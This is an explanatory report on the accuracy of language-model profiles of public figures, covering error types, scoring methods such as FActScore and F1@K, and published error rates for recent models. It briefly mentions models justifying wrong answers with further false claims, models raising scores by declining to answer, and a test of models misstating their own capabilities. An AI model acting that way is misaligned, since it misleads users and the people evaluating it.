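# How reliable are language models' profiles of public figures, and how can they be checked?

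## What is a generated profile, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in answer to a request, using statistical patterns from the enormous amount of text its developer trained it on. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When someone types "Tell me about" and a person's name, the program usually returns a few paragraphs that look like an encyclopedia entry, with the person's birth date, education, career in chronological order and perhaps a prize or a book. The result is a profile, a short factual description of a real person written by a language model. A claim is any statement in the profile that can be true or false by itself, such as the birth year. Some research papers call this an "atomic fact".

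The encyclopedia format suggests that the program has looked the person up in a file. Normally there is no file.

### How a model writes a profile

A language model writes a profile one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it computes which words are likely to follow everything written so far, and adds one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's completions are close to random. After it has trained on a great many sentences, "right", "around" and "back" are all likely completions. Since several continuations are plausible, the choice among them involves some randomness, and the same question can produce different answers. Two people who ask about the same senator may therefore receive profiles that differ in wording, and possibly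 in facts.

Developers call this stage pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained might continue the line "Tell me about Jane Smith" with a second interview question, because such lines often continue that way in ordinary text. The model learns to respond with a description in later training. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes this later stage as substantial post-training meant to make the model an effective assistant.

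When the model writes about a person without consulting any sources, it relies entirely on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call information held this way parametric memory. According to OpenAI, the weights hold no copies of the training documents, and each round of training only shifts the numbers slightly. The model therefore predicts the senator's birth date in the same way it predicts the adjectives around it, rather than looking it up in a stored record.

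That is OpenAI's account of its own product, and the company acknowledged an exception to it in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024). On rare occasions a model repeats text from its training data, and this is more likely when the text appears on many websites. A much-quoted sentence about a very famous person is therefore more likely to be repeated than anything written about an obscure one. Even then, the sentence appears without its source or date.

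Training data also stops at some point, and the date a developer gives for this is the knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026 with a cutoff of May 2026, which Anthropic describes as the date up to which the model's information is most extensive and reliable. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists May 18, 2026 for the company's most capable model and June 1 for its everyday one. For these models, the gap between the cutoff and the present is short at release, but it grows as long as people keep using them. By early December 2026, a model with a May cutoff lacks more than half a year of appointments, resignations and deaths. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from a "training data cutoff". The two dates can differ, although for that model both fall in January 2026. A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which its answers reflect a given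 source, is often earlier than the stated one.

A developer can work around the limits of a model's weights through retrieval, which means supplying the model with documents or search results to write from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) described an early version in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For each request, one component picked the closest passages and another wrote an answer from the request and those passages. Replacing the index of passages updated the system's answers without retraining the component that wrote them.

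However, a model that retrieves documents can still draw on its parametric memory. When Lewis and colleagues examined how their system generated the book title *The Sun Also Rises*, a retrieved passage seemed to matter for the start of the title, while the model's weights could supply the rest. A profile written from search results can likewise combine information from the results with information from the weights, and readers can't tell from the prose which is which.

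In current products, the model often decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation, it searches when information about a person might have changed and answers directly when the facts are established. A profile usually contains both kinds of information, such as a current job and a birthplace. Developers can instruct the model to search more or less often.

The same documentation gives an example of a request about the birth of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model sends a query, receives a Wikipedia page, and answers, with a citation, that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The tool limits quoted evidence to 150 characters, and here the quotation includes the date but ends before any birthplace. A reader has to open the page to check that Shannon was born in Petoskey.

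### Kinds of error

A language model's factual errors are usually called hallucinations. In this report, a hallucination is a false claim that the model presents as fact. This is close to Anthropic's definition, which is stating false information as if it were true. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that the output looks plausible and is produced without intent to deceive. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, use a wider definition that includes unverified statements as well as false ones. That definition is less suitable for profiles of real people, because a true remark about someone's childhood would count as a hallucination if nobody had ever put it online.

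Even in the narrow sense, the word covers very different mistakes, and a profile can also mislead without containing a false claim. Ilse Varnholt, an invented example, is a hydrologist who sat in a regional parliament from 2011 to 2019 and then ran the regional water agency until March 2026. A profile of her generated in December 2026 might go wrong in any of these ways.

| Kind of error | Sentence in the profile | The facts | Repair |
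|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | "She won the Tolvane Medal in 2014." | There is no Tolvane Medal. | Delete it. |
| Stale claim | "She heads the regional water agency." | She left in March 2026. | Update it and add a date. |
| Namesake error | "She rowed at the 1992 Olympics." | Another Ilse Varnholt did. | Settle who the subject is, then recheck every claim. |
| Misattributed work or quotation | "She wrote *Silt and Statute*." | A colleague wrote it. | Go to the book, or to the transcript of the speech. |
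| Wrong detail in a true event | "Her dam bill passed by 61 votes to 42." | It passed by 58 to 45. | Correct the figures. |
| Misleading omission | "She left parliament during an inquiry into her expenses." | True, but the inquiry cleared her. | Add the missing fact. |
| Opinion stated as fact | "She is the finest hydrologist of her generation." | No record could settle this. | Name whoever holds the view, or delete it. |

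There is no agreed list of the kinds of error. Mishra and colleagues describe six, which they illustrate with the footballer Lionel Messi, and their most useful idea is to ask what an editor would have to do to fix each one. If a profile puts Messi's birthday on June 12, the editor needs only one reference to change it to June 24. If it praises his "famous airplane kick", there is no correct version to substitute, so the editor has to delete the sentence. Confirming that something does not exist also takes more work than correcting a date, because the editor has to search several places. *PFME* (2024) adds another kind, in which the sentence's premise is false. If Varnholt was never a minister, changing a word or two won't fix "As transport minister, Varnholt cut rail fares."

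Both *PFME* and *FRED* (2025), which deals with financial text, object that three of the six categories (invented, subjective and unverifiable) lack clear criteria. *FRED* merges them into a single unverifiable class and adds new ones for errors of time and of number. The objection has some force. When Mishra and colleagues had pairs of trained students label the same responses, agreement was 75.1% on whether a sentence contained an error and 60.3% on its exact type. But an editor checking a profile needs the merged categories kept separate, because a medal that does not exist and a line of praise should be handled differently. *HAD* (2025) has a similar problem, because it puts confusion between individuals, confusion between time periods and the omission of key details in one class. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) suits profiles better because it has separate categories for outdatedness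 and incompleteness.

The table deliberately omits "unverifiable" because the word describes the state of the evidence, and an unverifiable claim may well be true. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "fabrication" for output that appears factual but that no known evidence can verify, which implies that the output is false. One of the Messi examples is that he enjoys singing for his family when he is free. Someone checking the profile can leave this sentence out for lack of a source, but has no grounds for recording it as an error, since it may be true.

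A stale claim can seem correct when checked against an old source. For example, a 2024 newspaper article and an archived staff page both support the statement that Varnholt heads the water agency. The checker therefore has to compare the source's date with the date when someone will read the profile.

Namesake errors are worse, because even a current and accurate source can confirm them. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia, and had models write a biography for each name from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Llama-2-13b-chat, a small model that is now old, described a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, but no such person existed. Another biography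 combined three people named John Hemming, beginning with an explorer of the Amazon and ending with a different man's physics degree. The model had the information to tell the namesakes apart, because the titles of the retrieved passages distinguished them. A checker who compares each claim separately with whatever page turns up will pass all of them. The checker should first establish which person the profile is about, then check that every claim is true of that person.

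Errors in a profile's list of works or its quotations are easy to miss because they look ordinary. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged a model's answers to scholarly questions and rarely caught false citation details. One caught them by chance, after noticing errors in their own name, an advantage most readers of a researcher's profile don't have. A profile can also misquote the right speaker. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) pairs sourced details with altered versions, and in one pair Joe Biden's "I never said I oppose fracking" becomes "I always said I oppose fracking". The speaker and the occasion, a 2020 presidential debate, are correct, so readers can find the change only by checking the transcript. Other pairs alter a detail of a true event, such as a court's vote that changes from 5–3 to 6–2, or an actor's birth year that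 changes from 1968 to 1969. These errors are easy to correct once noticed, but they are hard to notice because a search for the event finds plenty of pages confirming that it happened.

Fact-checking cannot catch omissions or opinions. The sentence about Varnholt's expenses is true, and a checker who goes through the text claim by claim will find nothing to correct. Only a comparison with a fuller, independent account shows what is missing. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write an encyclopedia using only the knowledge stored in their parameters, and tested how much an article's slant can change while its facts stay the same. They gave the same model left-leaning, neutral and conservative editorial instructions. In the article on the Malay people, all three versions asserted the same facts, but the left-leaning one used 13 terms from a list of left-associated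 vocabulary and the neutral one used two. Across the comparison, the instructions changed what the articles emphasized but barely affected their accuracy. A biography leaves at least as much room to choose what to include and emphasize.

### Public figures and reference data

This report uses "public figure" more loosely than the law does. The sense is close to OpenAI's when it gives public figures as an example of people whose information "appears multiple times on the public internet". The group includes heads of state, legislators, athletes, executives and novelists. It also includes researchers whose public traces amount to a staff page, a list of publications and a few conference programmes, because people ask models about them, often before a meeting or an invitation, and the answer takes the same form as a profile of a president.

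The amount of material a checker has to work with varies along that range. The encyclopedia that Saeed and Razniewski built began with a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and grew as the model wrote articles on the names linked in its earlier articles. Wikipedia covered 56.7% of the subjects, which included organizations and events as well as people. A model will write an article whether or not Wikipedia has one. Some of the subjects may not exist, and Saeed and Razniewski warn that a page about a subject is not evidence that it does.

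Many of these errors do little harm when a profile is only read on a screen, because the reader can doubt it and ask again. They matter more when the profile becomes reference data, whether stored in a database, published, or used in a study as ground truth (the answer key for marking other answers). A stored profile tends to lose the record of which model wrote it and when, and without that record a speaker directory will go on listing Varnholt as head of the water agency for years. If researchers test how well voters know their former representatives and use the profile as the answer key, a voter who correctly says that Varnholt has left the agency is marked wrong, and the error becomes part of the study's findings about voters.

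Large collections of model-generated material already exist. GPTKB is a database of some 100 million statements extracted from a language model. Grokipedia is a generated encyclopedia from the company xAI, which discloses no methodology, according to Saeed and Razniewski. Their own encyclopedia has about 1.3 million public articles. They call it an artifact for research and auditing, warn that any article may be fabricated, conflated or outdated, and do not intend it for profiling individuals or supporting decisions about them. Most of the articles have not been audited, and in those they did audit, they checked about ten claims each.

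## How is the accuracy of a profile measured?

A profile's accuracy score depends on what the checker counts as one claim, which source the checker compares each claim with, and how the checker scores a model's refusal to answer. Most published scores come from some version of FActScore, a procedure from 2023.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, found whole sentences too coarse to mark. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported information with unsupported. They therefore marked each piece separately:

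1. They drew 183 people from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, spreading the sample across nationalities and degrees of fame. Everyone in it had a Wikipedia page.
2. They gave each system the request "Tell me a bio of" with the person's name, and set aside the answers in which the system declined.
3. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, split each biography into short claims, and human annotators corrected the split where it was too coarse or too fine.
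4. Professional fact-checkers removed claims that had nothing to do with the request, then looked for each remaining claim in English Wikipedia and labelled it supported or not supported.
5. For each biography they took the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, and then averaged the shares.

In symbols, if a profile makes N claims and the reference source supports S of them, its factual precision is

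f = S / N

and the system's score is the mean over the n people for whom it wrote a profile:

FActScore = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia shows how the labels work. It listed three television programmes she had appeared in, and it broke down into eight claims. Wikipedia supported four of them, including her appearance in the first programme, but not her appearances in the other two. The remaining two claims were that those other programmes are television shows. The annotators labelled these irrelevant because they only elaborate on unsupported claims. The sentence scores 4/6 if the irrelevant claims are excluded and 4/8 if they are counted.

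Step 4 seems to exclude irrelevant claims from the denominator, but the published scores match the published label counts only if those claims are included. The last two columns below show scores recalculated from those counts, first without the irrelevant claims and then with each refusal counted as a zero.

| System (2023) | Answered | Claims per profile | FActScore | Irrelevant claims removed | Refusals counted as zero |
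|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% | about 49% | 42.3% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% | about 65% | 50.0% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% | about 85% | 64.9% |

All three systems are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But the spread within a row shows how much a score can depend on the counting method. Two defensible methods gave PerplexityAI scores twenty points apart on the same biographies.

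The human work cost $4 per biography. When two annotators labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the system. Later studies usually use a language model, called an LLM judge, to split the text into claims and decide whether each one is correct.

### What precision leaves out

Factual precision doesn't measure what a profile leaves out. A profile that says only "Ilse Varnholt is a hydrologist" scores 100% if that is true. Min and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give a less extreme example, a biography of Mary I of England that makes only accurate statements but never explains how she returned to the line of succession after being excluded.

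Precision also gives every claim the same weight. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects scores in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They collected answers to 6,733 queries and had a model falsify the most important piece of information in each answer, leaving the rest almost untouched. In one answer, the model changed Geronimo from a leader of the Apache to a leader of the Sioux. The average FActScore for open-ended requests, which include biographies, fell only from 83.6% to 78.8%, and it did not change when the model deleted the key information instead.

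Their remedy is to label some claims as vital and score those separately. It worked well for questions with a single answer and less well for biographies, because nobody has settled whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace. Someone compiling a directory that will store only a birth year and a current post already knows which claims matter. They need the error rates for those two fields, and an average over thirty assorted claims is a poor guide to either.

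A profile can get a high accuracy score from claims that aren't about its subject. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model's answer to a request for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then that garden designers consider climate and soil. An automatic checker accepted nearly every claim.

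### Recall, F1@K and refusals

The usual partner of precision is recall, the share of what should be in a text that is actually there. That requires a complete list of what should be there, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such a list infeasible for open-ended writing. Researchers instead pick a number, K, of supported claims that they would expect in a good answer. With S again the number of supported claims,

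R = min(1, S / K)

Recall rises with each supported claim until there are K of them, and then stops. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If K is 26, the one-line profile of Varnholt has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/26, so its F1@K is 0.07. A profile with 30 claims, 27 of them supported, has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.95.

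This happened in practice when Amatya and colleagues retrained one small model by five published methods and scored its biographies with K = 20. After one method, the model wrote single-sentence biographies with an average of 0.6 claims. Their precision was the highest of the group, at 0.37 compared with 0.35 before retraining, but their F1@K was by far the lowest, at about 0.04 compared with 0.37 before retraining.

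Nothing about the person determines K, though, and the choice changes the score a lot. *HalluLens* (2025) cites scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178, so an F1@K score means little unless K is reported with it. Many studies set K to the median number of claims among the models they compare, so adding one model that makes many claims can lower the scores of all the others.

Recall at a budget also measures only quantity. A profile that lists 26 minor film credits earns full recall at K = 26, even if it omits the actor's criminal conviction. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) comes closer to what a reader would want, with a list of specific points that each answer should cover. Each point scores 1 if the answer covers it, 0.5 if the answer covers it imprecisely, 0 if the answer omits it and −2 if the answer contradicts it. The total is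 divided by the number of points, counting each contradicted point twice. With ten equally important points, an answer that covers eight and omits two scores 0.8, while one that covers eight and contradicts two scores (8 − 4) / 12, or 0.33. However, somebody has to write the list for each person.

An accuracy measure also needs a rule for scoring refusals. FActScore leaves them out of the average, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. F1@K is zero when no claim is supported, so an honest "I don't know this person" scores the same as a profile in which every claim is false. Neither rule suits reference data, where a blank entry is much less harmful than a wrong one.

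Counting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately avoids the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* does this for two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on the share of all questions answered correctly, but far behind on the share of attempted questions answered correctly, at 24% against 46%. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims with every FActScore, which would let readers at least see whether caution or brevity produced the score.

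### VeriScore

FActScore treats everything in a text as a claim to check. This is tolerable for a dry biography but fails when a profile includes praise, advice or a figure of speech. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed what the checker extracts and where it searches for evidence.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, defined as descriptions of a single event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. A language model reads each sentence along with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns such as "she" with names, and it skips opinions. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, and the model compares the claim with the titles and snippets of up to ten results and labels it supported or unsupported. The final score is F1@K, averaged over the answers, with K set to 26 for biographies. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with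 GPT-5 as the extracting and checking model.

VeriScore checks larger claims than FActScore, which affects the precision score. VeriScore counts "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, so if a profile gives the wrong year, the whole claim fails. FActScore would probably split the sentence into three claims and count two as correct. Both approaches are reasonable, but their precision figures are not directly comparable.

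Under both methods, "unsupported" is a much broader category than "false". Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted only nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135, usually because no result mentioned some part of the claim. The 320 claims came from many kinds of writing, including explanations of history that are hard to confirm from a search snippet. For biographies, the difference between "unsupported" and "false" is probably smaller. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, which appeared in Google Books but not in her Wikipedia article.

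The claim error rate is the share of claims that a checker judges false. One minus the precision is normally higher, because it also includes claims that the checker could not settle.

### When the source is silent or out of date

A reference source can lead a checker to accept false claims and reject true ones. Suppose a model writes this profile of Ilse Varnholt, the invented hydrologist, in December 2026: "Ilse Varnholt is a hydrologist. She sat in the regional parliament from 2011 to 2019 and heads the regional water agency. She won the Tolvane Medal in 2014 and published a memoir in 2021." A checker compares it with a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023, the same month as the copy Min and colleagues used for their automatic scoring. The memoir is real, but her Wikipedia article has never mentioned it.

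| Claim | In December 2026 | Verdict from the 2023 copy |
|---|---|---|
| She is a hydrologist. | True | Supported |
| She sat in parliament from 2011 to 2019. | True | Supported |
| She heads the water agency. | Stale: she left in March 2026 | Supported |
| She won the Tolvane Medal in 2014. | Invented | Not supported |
| She published a memoir in 2021. | True | Not supported |

The score of three out of five matches the number of true claims, but only because two wrong verdicts cancel out. One false claim was counted as true, and one true claim was not. If the model had written that Varnholt ran the agency until March 2026, four claims would be true, but the score would drop to two out of five because a copy from 2023 would not mention a departure in 2026.

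*HalluLens* separates two questions that call for different sources. An old copy of a source is useful for checking whether a model departs from the material it learned from, as long as the copy dates from the same period as that material. Checking whether an answer is true today requires a current source, so a score from the first kind of check doesn't show whether the answer is still true. Amatya and colleagues found that moving from web search to a 2023 copy of Wikipedia lowered the measured precision of the same long biographies by about twenty points, though live search also has gaps.

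### From claims to whole profiles

Anyone who stores a profile wants to know whether it contains an error, which an error rate per claim does not directly show. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such rates. One of the company's models listed the relevant claims in each answer, and further runs of the same model checked them on the web in batches of ten, marking each true, false or unsure. On biography requests from the FActScore set, GPT-5's reasoning version had an error rate of 3.7% with browsing disabled and 1.0% with browsing enabled.

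If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that a profile of N claims contains no errors is (1 − e)^N. For 30 claims with a 3.7% error rate, that is 0.963^30, or about 32%.

| Claims in the profile | Free of error at 3.7% per claim | Free of error at 1% per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 90% |
| 30 | 32% | 74% |
| 60 | 10% | 55% |

A model that gets 96% of claims right would produce a profile with at least one error about two times in three. For 95% of 30-claim profiles to have no errors, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.17%, or one claim in nearly 600.

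The estimate that 32% of profiles contain no false claims is only a reference point, because it assumes that errors are independent. If 100 profiles of 30 claims each contain 111 false claims, the error rate per claim is 3.7% however the errors are distributed. If they are spread as evenly as possible, every profile contains at least one. If they come in groups of six, only 18 or 19 profiles are affected and more than 80% have no errors. In the extreme case, four profiles could contain them all.

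There are good reasons to expect errors to cluster. A model may have a lot of information about one person and almost none about another. If a profile confuses Varnholt with the Olympic rower of the same name, it is likely to include the rower's club, coach and medals too. Early mistakes also lead to later ones. In tests of question answering, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found that models that had given a wrong answer went on to justify it with further false claims. GPT-4 identified 87% of those claims as wrong when shown them on their own, so it made most of them because it had already given the wrong answer, not because it lacked the knowledge to avoid them.

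Clustering also makes small studies less certain than they look. Five hundred profiles with twenty claims each yield 10,000 verdicts, but the verdicts are not independent. *It's All Training* (2026) therefore calculates its margins of error by repeatedly resampling its 500 subjects, keeping each subject's claims together. Resampling individual claims would make the results seem more precise than they are.

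The surest way to learn how many profiles are accurate throughout is to check them and count. For *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), researchers checked 50 of GPT-4's biographies by hand, using Google. Only about a quarter contained no claims that the researchers judged false or could not verify. GPT-4 is now old, and few developers publish an equivalent count for newer models.

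OpenAI publishes an error rate per answer for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but it leaves out minor errors, which the rate per claim includes. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims from GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. With seven or eight claims per answer, a 4.5% error rate would affect about 29% of answers if errors were independent. Part of the difference may also come from errors clustering in the same answers. A birth year that is off by one might count as a minor error in a conversation, but it would still be a wrong entry in a database.

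## How often do current models get people wrong?

The most direct measurement of a recent model is still OpenAI's biography test of August 2025, in which GPT-5's reasoning version got 3.7% of claims wrong from memory and 1.0% with web access. Newer models probably do better, but most of their published tests don't cover biographies. Published error rates for GPT-5 alone range from 1% to 81%, depending on the test.

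### Biographies by OpenAI's models in 2025

An earlier reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), o3, graded the responses to these FActScore requests. Because o3 searched the web in both versions of the test, "browsing" in the table refers only to the model that wrote the biography.

| Model | Wrong claims, no browsing | Wrong claims, browsing |
|---|---|---|
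| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 nano (reasoning) | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 (fast version) | 6.9% | not published |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | not published |

A newer model is not always a more reliable source on people, at least when it writes from memory. In OpenAI's chart, the two worst results without browsing came from o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models released only that April. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length, had less than a quarter of o3's error rate. Even the fast version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on biographies, although its error rate was 26% lower in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing.

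The same chart covers LongFact, a set of requests for detailed answers about concepts and about particular things, such as people and places. In answers about particular things, o3 got 7.9% of claims wrong, a third of its rate on biographies. GPT-5's reasoning version got 1.4% wrong, compared with 3.7% on biographies. Much of the gap is probably due to the FActScore list, which deliberately includes obscure people. A general factuality score may understate how often models make errors in profiles.

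Browsing helped the weakest models most. In OpenAI's second chart, o4-mini's rate fell from 37.7% to 5.1%, slightly below o3's.

The charts don't show how many claims each model made or how often it declined to write. This matters for GPT-5 mini, which matched the full model at 3.7%. On SimpleQA's short factual questions without web access, the full model answered 55% correctly and the mini version 22%. The mini version evidently has much less factual knowledge, so it presumably matched the full model on biographies by making fewer claims.

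OpenAI published a human check of its grading only for a separate test, which used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. People judged claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch errors that the people had missed. Still, disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with the 4.5% error rate that GPT-5's reasoning version had in that test. If the checked claims were typical and the grader was wrong in only a tenth of the disagreements, it would have misjudged 2.5% of all claims, which is more than half of that error rate.

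Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the same grader, o3, scored them all. There is also little sign that o3 graded its own biographies leniently, since it rejected almost a quarter of the claims in them.

### What OpenAI has published before and since

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, to test how often its models hallucinated about people. The reported hallucination rates were 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. As in the biography test, the newer reasoning models did worse than a predecessor. OpenAI later opened a "safety evaluations hub", which Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes as a page for sharing such rates regularly. But the hallucination sections of the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, contain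 no PersonQA results, so the series is now mainly of historical interest.

Later figures come mostly from general conversations. According to Aigazine, a news site that summarised the GPT-5.2 system card, 1.1% of claims were wrong for GPT-5's reasoning version, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The shares of answers with at least one major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% respectively.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the ones OpenAI gave four months earlier for what was supposed to be the same GPT-5 model, also on prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT use. Back then, 4.5% of its claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers had a major error. The rate per claim then fell to a quarter of its earlier level, while the rate per answer rose by half. Different prompts could explain this, as could a grader that splits answers into more claims. Whatever the reason, figures from different cards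 shouldn't be used to show a trend.

OpenAI sometimes gives only a relative figure. In August 2026 it updated GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main model. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports the company's finding that the updated model gave answers with a factual error about 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant. Without a starting rate, readers can't tell whether errors fell from about 30% to 10% of answers or from about 3% to 1%.

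OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI recorded whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both counts, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates will be much higher than in normal use, because it picked conversations that are prone to error.

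That selection probably also makes a new model look better than it is. If earlier models failed on all of these conversations, a model that is no better overall but has different gaps in its knowledge will look like an improvement. Users also flag only the errors they notice. Someone reading about a stranger has no reason to flag a birth year that is off by one, so the test may contain few of the mistakes that matter most in a profile.

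Another figure from the same launch probably doesn't measure errors about people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", with 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark appears under alignment, and the accompanying text describes a test of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities. Astra was three times less likely to err on that test, which matches the ratio between the two percentages.

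The figure also changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day, according to archived copies of the announcement that Forlini (2026) examined in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and test run. That variation is as large as the figure itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items.

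### People who checked their own lives

A grader with a web browser can't confirm a fact that isn't online. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided this problem by grading biographies of himself. He is a software engineering researcher who is not widely known and has no known namesakes. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he sent the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" to 33 models through APIs rather than chat websites, turning off randomness where a model allowed it. He then counted the false statements in each reply.

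Thirteen models made no errors, among them GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.1 made two, the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro made four and Grok 4 made nine. An OpenAI model with downloadable weights, gpt-oss-20b, made the most errors, at least ten. Another model, Qwen3-235B, produced only a statement that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which he accepts as correct.

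Many of the errors were close to the truth. The researcher received his doctorate from the University of Rennes 1 in 2008, but various models dated it to 2007 or 2009, or placed it in Lille or Bordeaux. GPT-4 overstated his age by three years, and Grok 4 listed photography as one of his interests. Five models placed him in research groups with plausible but wrong names and acronyms. Several credited him with other people's software, including a tool that his former students had built without him.

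Three models from two companies also wrongly called him a European Research Council laureate. Anyone who had checked the first model's answer against the second's would have thought the honour was confirmed.

The error counts are hard to turn into rates because the longest biography was eight times as long as the shortest, which came from GPT-5 nano, one of the thirteen models with no errors. A single error-free biography is also weak evidence, since a model that gets 10% of claims wrong will still write 30 independent claims without an error about once in 24 attempts. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made zero, two and zero errors. GPT-5.1 also did worse than the other two in the figures from the GPT-5.2 card, but with only one biography per model, the pattern here may be chance.

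Nobody else marked the biographies, and the paper has small discrepancies. Its text mentions 29 models but its table lists 33, and it reports eight errors for GPT-4 in one place and seven in another. The test will also be hard to repeat, because the paper prints the correct answers next to the false ones and future models may train on it.

Monperrus then tested whether models could do the marking instead of him. He gave five language-model judges a list of all the false claims he had found and asked which of those claims appeared in each biography. Precision here is the share of a judge's flags that were correct, recall is the share of the known errors that it flagged, and F1 is again their harmonic mean.

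| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The judges had a list of the known errors and only had to match claims against it, which is much easier than fact-checking but can't reveal errors missing from the list. Even so, the best judge missed one known error in eight. That model had also made four errors in the biography it wrote, so recognising a false claim on a list is a different skill from not writing one.

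In a later self-audit, *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined a book of 366 daily anecdotes about her life that she had drafted with several OpenAI models in 2025. The models received a template, two sample days with personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her records. An LLM judge compared each anecdote with her memoirs, talks and other documents. It found support for only 12, so the other 354 (96.7%) failed.

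Most of the failed days describe scenes for which no record exists. The records contradicted only 19 days, or 5.2%. In another 227, the judge found a real person or setting inside an apparently invented scene, and in the remaining 108 it found nothing it could verify. Some of the unrecorded scenes could have happened. The judge was also sometimes wrong. It flagged statements about her education as false, but she confirmed that they were true. When other models re-rated a sample of 60 days, they found roughly the same failure rate but disagreed on the categories.

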